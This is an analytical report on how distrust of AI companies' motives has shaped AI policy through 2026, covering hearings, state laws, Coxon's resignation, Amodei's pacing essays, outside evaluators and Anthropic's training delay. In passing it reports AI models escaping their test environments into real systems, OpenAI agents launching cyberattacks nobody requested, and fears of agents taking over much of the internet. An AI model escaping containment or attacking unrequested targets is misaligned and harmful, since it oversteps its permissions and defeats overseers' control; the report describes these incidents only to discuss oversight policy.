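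People with a stake in a claim can also be nearly right about it. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Company leaders had expected slightly too much progress, while independent experts, professional-level forecasters and the public had all expected too little. Someone who assumed that the leaders' six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true would have done well. These forecasts were about AI's capabilities, so the leaders' near-accuracy is only indirect evidence about their warnings of catastrophe.

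## How suspicion of motives has entered AI policy

Distrust of AI companies has supported arguments both for and against regulation. A politician who thinks the companies' warnings are a sales pitch can conclude that the danger doesn't require new laws, while one who thinks the companies put profit first can conclude that they won't regulate themselves and that the government must.

Politicians often mention companies' motives, but that alone doesn't show that suspicion affected a decision. The evidence is stronger when an official gives suspicion as the reason for a vote, when a bill changes after an accusation about motives, or when a rule makes sense only if its drafters doubted the companies' word.

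### Disputes from 2019 to 2025

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only a small version, saying that people might use the full model to produce fake news or spam. Some AI researchers accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

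The accusation probably didn't cause OpenAI to release the full GPT-2 model. The company had promised from the start to discuss its strategy again after six months, and in August two graduate students published their own copy of the full model, so holding back the original no longer achieved much. No government had a decision to make. The episode mattered more as a precedent, because critics could answer later warnings by recalling that GPT-2 had turned out to be harmless.

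Sam Altman met little suspicion when he proposed licences for powerful AI at a Senate hearing in May 2023. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies pleading for regulation before. But another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, warned of regulatory capture, saying that rules could look impressive while mainly keeping out small companies.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed that hearing and five others that the same subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, a total of 15 hours of testimony from 21 people. She sorted short passages into themes and found three beliefs that industry witnesses often voiced and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies must build it to protect American values.

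Senators sometimes repeated witnesses' claims without the caveats. Altman said OpenAI hoped to help cure cancer one day but that its systems couldn't do so yet. At a later hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". He also dismissed a pause in AI development, comparing the race between companies to a gold rush and saying, "I don't think it's going to happen."

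Leach attributes these shared beliefs to the industry's influence, but her method can't show where the senators got them. Many politicians believed in technological progress and competition with China long before they met Altman. She also counts ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives, which doesn't match her total of 21. The ten seem to include Marcus and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. She lists both men under academia as well as industry, and both wanted stricter rules.

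The hearings are therefore better evidence of trust than of suspicion. In September 2023, despite Marcus's warning, Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body much like the one Altman had suggested. Congress never created it, but nobody has shown that fear of regulatory capture was the reason.

In 2024, supporters and opponents of California's Senate Bill 1047 questioned each other's motives. Supporters said that companies that had promised to test their models were resisting a law that would require them to do so. Opponents accused the bill's backers of exploiting science-fiction fears. They also pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, had co-founded an AI safety company that might profit from it.

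Hendrycks gave up his stake in the company to answer the charge, so suspicion changed one person's conduct. Any effect on the bill is harder to find. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes, and could give the public a false sense of security. He didn't accuse its supporters of exaggerating. A governor can leave his real reasons out of a veto message, but no public evidence shows that doubts about anyone's sincerity persuaded him.

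Distrust had a clearer effect on the law that followed. Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate advanced AI, and their 2025 report recommended a "trust but verify" approach. One of its examples was the tobacco industry, which had hidden what it knew about its products' harms. California's Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed that September, followed much of this advice. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. A legislature that trusted the companies would have had less reason to pass these rules. However, the experts' distrust was general and didn't depend on why any company had warned about extinction.

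Suspicion of motives has also been used to argue against regulation. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. He was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, described his fear of AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the company had supported exempting smaller developers. Senate Bill 53 applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

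In December 2025 President Trump signed an order, which Sacks had helped shape, aimed at curtailing state AI laws. Sacks's accusation gave supporters of this policy someone to blame, but the policy would probably have been the same without it, despite what the order's timing suggests. The administration's allies had already tried to block state AI laws that summer, months before he made the accusation. Sacks may have sincerely believed his theory and still wanted the order for other reasons, such as sparing companies from 50 sets of rules.

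### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. Within roughly a week of each other that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models had escaped from their tests and gained access to real computer systems.

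On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had done research there and at OpenAI for three years, and he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) notes that sceptics have seen such warnings as advertising. Coxon expected this reaction and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt".

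*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that the whistleblower left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Mills he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he could profit if his warning made the whole industry look powerful. But he was calling for restraint that would probably hurt OpenAI too, so greed is an unlikely explanation for his warning.

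Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he believed what he wrote, but he did not accuse anyone of a cover-up. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but worried that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners in the future. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems' behaviour match human values and intentions) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. A company is unlikely to ask a senior employee to say that to advertise its product.

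The following weekend, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he gave two reasons for wanting to slow down, neither of them Coxon's resignation. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

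Amodei's plan had three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argued that a coordinated slowdown now would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

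That last point makes the proposal more practical but less informative about his motives, because an insincere company could also support a slowdown that doesn't put it at a disadvantage to its rivals. Karpf thinks readers can't approach the essay neutrally. He writes that people who believe Amodei is "the good AI guy" will see responsible leadership in it, and people who think he is a huckster will see more hucksterism.

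The only step Anthropic took immediately was to commit to the outside evaluators, which Amodei called the key to making any promise to slow down verifiable. A company that expected everyone to believe it wouldn't have needed to do this, so in this case disbelief does seem to have influenced what Anthropic offered.

### Executives take sides

*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes how other executives responded. Altman supported slowing development but not stopping it, and OpenAI also committed to outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed work.

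Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, arguing that each company already had good reason to make its models safe because it faced "significant liability" if they caused harm. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, said market forces were enough and that "we don't need any new laws". Satya Nadella of Microsoft liked the idea of evaluators but warned against letting "a handful of entities" control the effort. His worry resembles the regulatory capture theory, though he accused nobody of bad faith.

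Musk proposed that competing AI companies spend a week or two examining each other's new models, since they understand the technology and have "an incentive to keep the others honest". People who doubt Anthropic's account of its model might believe it if OpenAI's engineers confirmed it. But the leading companies all have an interest in looking safe enough to avoid strict laws, so each might go easy on the others if it expected the same in return.

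### Trump calls the danger a hoax

On Monday 14 September, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to AP's *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026). RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he also named himself "the Hoax Buster" and compared the fears to warnings about climate change. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he said he was himself a sufficient guardrail.

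Trump's charge went further than the advertising theory. People who think AI companies exaggerate to sell their products can still want rules for those products, but anyone who thinks the danger is a hoax spread by conspirators would see any rule against it as part of the plot. The charge was also awkward for an administration that wanted American AI companies to win the race with China, because several of those companies' chief executives were by then giving the warnings themselves.

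It is hard to attribute any particular decision to the hoax theory. Trump had opposed state AI laws for most of a year before he used the word "hoax". Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reports that on 21 September he again dismissed the warnings and vowed to speed up work on "super intelligence". Yet that same month, while hosting a state visit from China, his administration took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the Anthropic chief executive praised those steps and noted that a later White House Accord on Super Intelligence had called for measures similar to his outside evaluators. If the administration had acted consistently on the hoax theory, it would have had no reason to want the hotline or the accord's measures.

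### What legislators did

Senator Bernie Sanders reached the opposite conclusion to Trump's. The day after Coxon's announcement, he said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He argued that "the very people building this technology admit" that it could threaten humanity's future. Sanders distrusted the companies but believed their warnings, and he saw their self-interest as a reason to regulate.

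Later in September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. Sanders had called for AI safeguards before Coxon resigned, so the resignation may have affected the bill's timing more than its content. By November, Casar was describing a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress, the magazine Reason reported. A narrower bill is easier to pass, which is a simpler explanation for the change than new doubt about the warnings.

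No member of Congress appears to have publicly dropped an AI bill because of the hoax charge. The November elections changed the prospects for legislation much more. *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Democrats won both the House and the Senate and that Senate Democrats were preparing a comprehensive AI bill. Trump would still have to sign it, unless Congress could override his veto. A veto message calling the danger a hoax would be the most direct evidence so far that suspicion had decided a policy.

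Congress will also have to decide whether a federal law should override state ones. Under the capture theory, a company trying to shape the rules for its own benefit should want one federal law that it helped to write, and protection from lawsuits if it complies. But Amodei, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and doesn't think that obeying AI laws should shield a company from liability.

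That position is evidence against the crudest version of the capture theory, but it doesn't rule out a subtler one, since Anthropic already does much of the testing that Amodei wants to make compulsory. He also now prefers to block models that become too capable without better safeguards, rather than limit the computing power that companies spend on research. Parekh points out that a limit on computing power would directly reduce demand for chips. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters that prefers the limit on computing power. The group disagrees with Amodei about which method would work, but doesn't accuse him of choosing the one that suits Anthropic.

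### Outside evaluators

If people don't believe what a company says about itself, someone else can check it. Amodei's proposal would give evaluators desks, badges and laptops inside each company. They would examine the training process and the finished models, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. People who trusted the evaluators could then rely on their reports instead of guessing whether the company was sincere.

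METR's researchers have already had such access at Anthropic, which invited them to review internal data and interview staff. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The researchers thought help from AI was a large part of the reason.

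METR's finding supports Amodei's claim that AI development had sped up, which outsiders could not have confirmed from press releases. It doesn't show why he made the claim. The finding came out about two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and an investor could read it as good news. An evaluator can establish that a warning is accurate without establishing the company's motive, but accuracy is usually what matters for policy.

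Karpf compares AI evaluators with bank supervisors and objects that monitoring is weak without penalties, and that an AI company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small and not independent enough, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also suspects that the arrangement is a way to avoid real oversight.

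Evaluators have some influence even without legal powers, because a company that expelled them would attract attention. That influence is greatest while people are watching and the company has promised something specific. It would be much weaker in a quieter dispute, such as one over whether a safety test was thorough enough, because few outsiders would notice if the evaluators gave way.

Amodei's second essay partly answers Karpf. It calls for a law that would require evaluators and independent testing and let the government block the release of a dangerous model, or even its training. Parekh describes the power to block training as close to a "license to train". OpenAI published an essay the same day calling for shared limits on AI's capabilities, but it proposed no government role or means of enforcement. Until Congress passes something like Amodei's proposal, Karpf's objection applies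 to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Incident reports and audits

Several states already have AI rules that carry penalties. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. The New York law applies to developers of advanced AI with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as the trade publication The Paypers reported in November.

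An incident report gives officials information that the company might have preferred to withhold or present favorably. It can also correct mistaken suspicions. If users think a company is hiding a dangerous failure, the state can check whether it filed a report. But reporting depends on the company noticing the incident and deciding that it meets the legal definition.

California defines an incident narrowly. Most of its categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. A model that escaped its test environment and hurt nobody would probably count only if it had deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. California also exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries. Officials will learn more than the public, and people who distrust both the company and the government will have little new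 evidence to judge by.

The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that New York's law covers, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. Karpf's comparison with banking still applies, since a penalty has to be large enough to change a company's calculations. If a company is caught hiding an incident, lawsuits and lost customers might cost it more than the fine.

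Illinois went further in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315, which is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. An auditor doesn't have to wait for the company to report a problem, and a yearly schedule prevents the company from inviting outsiders only when it expects a good result.

Audits have familiar weaknesses. An auditor who depends on a client for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient. Checking whether a company followed its own safety plan doesn't show whether the plan was good enough. AI can also change a lot in two years, so by 2028 auditors may be examining systems very different from those the legislators had in mind. Even so, polls show broad public support for independent standards, and audits are the closest thing to them that any state has enacted.

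### The November delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next model, from November to January. He said the company needed the time mainly to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment, and that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Ortutay reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if the work wasn't good enough by January.

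The strength of this signal depends on what Anthropic gave up. Amodei argued that six weeks was substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month gap.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project think the delay will have a much smaller effect on the arrival of dangerous AI. They also estimated the effects of the waiting periods that Amodei proposed, during which a company could not use a new model to help build more capable ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to make separate estimates for superintelligence:

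| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | No estimate |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60-day waiting period (60–90 days for Lifland) | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |

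The first estimate is a median, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. It is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic has continued its other research. When pretraining begins in January, its researchers will presumably have better methods than they had in November and will make up much of the lost time. The waiting-period estimates assume that companies apply the rule to every new model for years, rather than once.

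What a company gives up to send a signal is different from how much everyone else benefits, and a sincere sacrifice can still achieve little. In this case, however, the sacrifice and the benefit are connected. If the delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only a few days, it probably sets back Anthropic's useful capabilities by about as little, which makes it a smaller sacrifice than it sounds.

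Investors didn't treat the delay as a loss. Anthropic's shares had started trading on 19 November and had fallen below their initial price of $83 the following week, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. On the day of the announcement, they rose 15.9% to close at $106.45. If companies learn to expect that reward, an insincere company will also have a reason to delay.

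In the earlier worked example, sincere companies delayed a product 30% of the time and strategic ones 5%, so a delay raised an observer's belief in a company's sincerity from 50% to about 86%. Suppose investors approve of delays, so strategic companies now delay 20% of the time. Of 100 companies of each kind, 30 sincere and 20 strategic ones would delay, and a delay would raise the observer's belief only to 60%, the same level as after a warning alone.

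The share price is an imperfect test, though. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and investors may have been buying shares for that reason. (On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had indeed found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.) Anthropic also couldn't have known how the market would react, and a signal's value depends on what the company expected to lose when it made the decision.

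The timing also weakens the signal. Karpf had complained that Anthropic had not postponed its share sale, and the company announced the training delay only after the sale had raised $81 billion. OpenAI disclosed the same day that it had paused training its most capable models in September, so Anthropic may have lost little ground to its closest rival.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), asked whether the pause was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next few weeks refining them anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Evaluators working inside the company could check whether the delay was real by comparing it with Anthropic's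 earlier plans.

Anthropic's staffing changes may be a better signal. Nolan reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These people can't build models while doing other work, and hundreds of colleagues would notice if the moves had not happened. Security work also protects Anthropic's own property, so the moves are not purely a sacrifice.

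Much of the published criticism came from people who wanted Anthropic to do more. Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction but wanted companies to pause AI research as soon as possible. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was harsher, calculating that the 14-day waiting periods would add only 84 days even if six more generations of models remained before AI escaped human control. Neither argument depends on Amodei being insincere. However, these writers follow AI safety closely, and nobody appears to have surveyed the wider public about whether the delay made Anthropic more believable.

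The delay also followed weeks of pressure on Anthropic. Days before the share sale, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety said that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day trading began. Anthropic may have acted partly in response, in which case distrust had some effect on its conduct even if the company was sincere.

January is a stricter test of Anthropic's sincerity than November was. If Anthropic extends the delay while a competitor releases a stronger model, it will lose customers, which an insincere company would be much less likely to accept.
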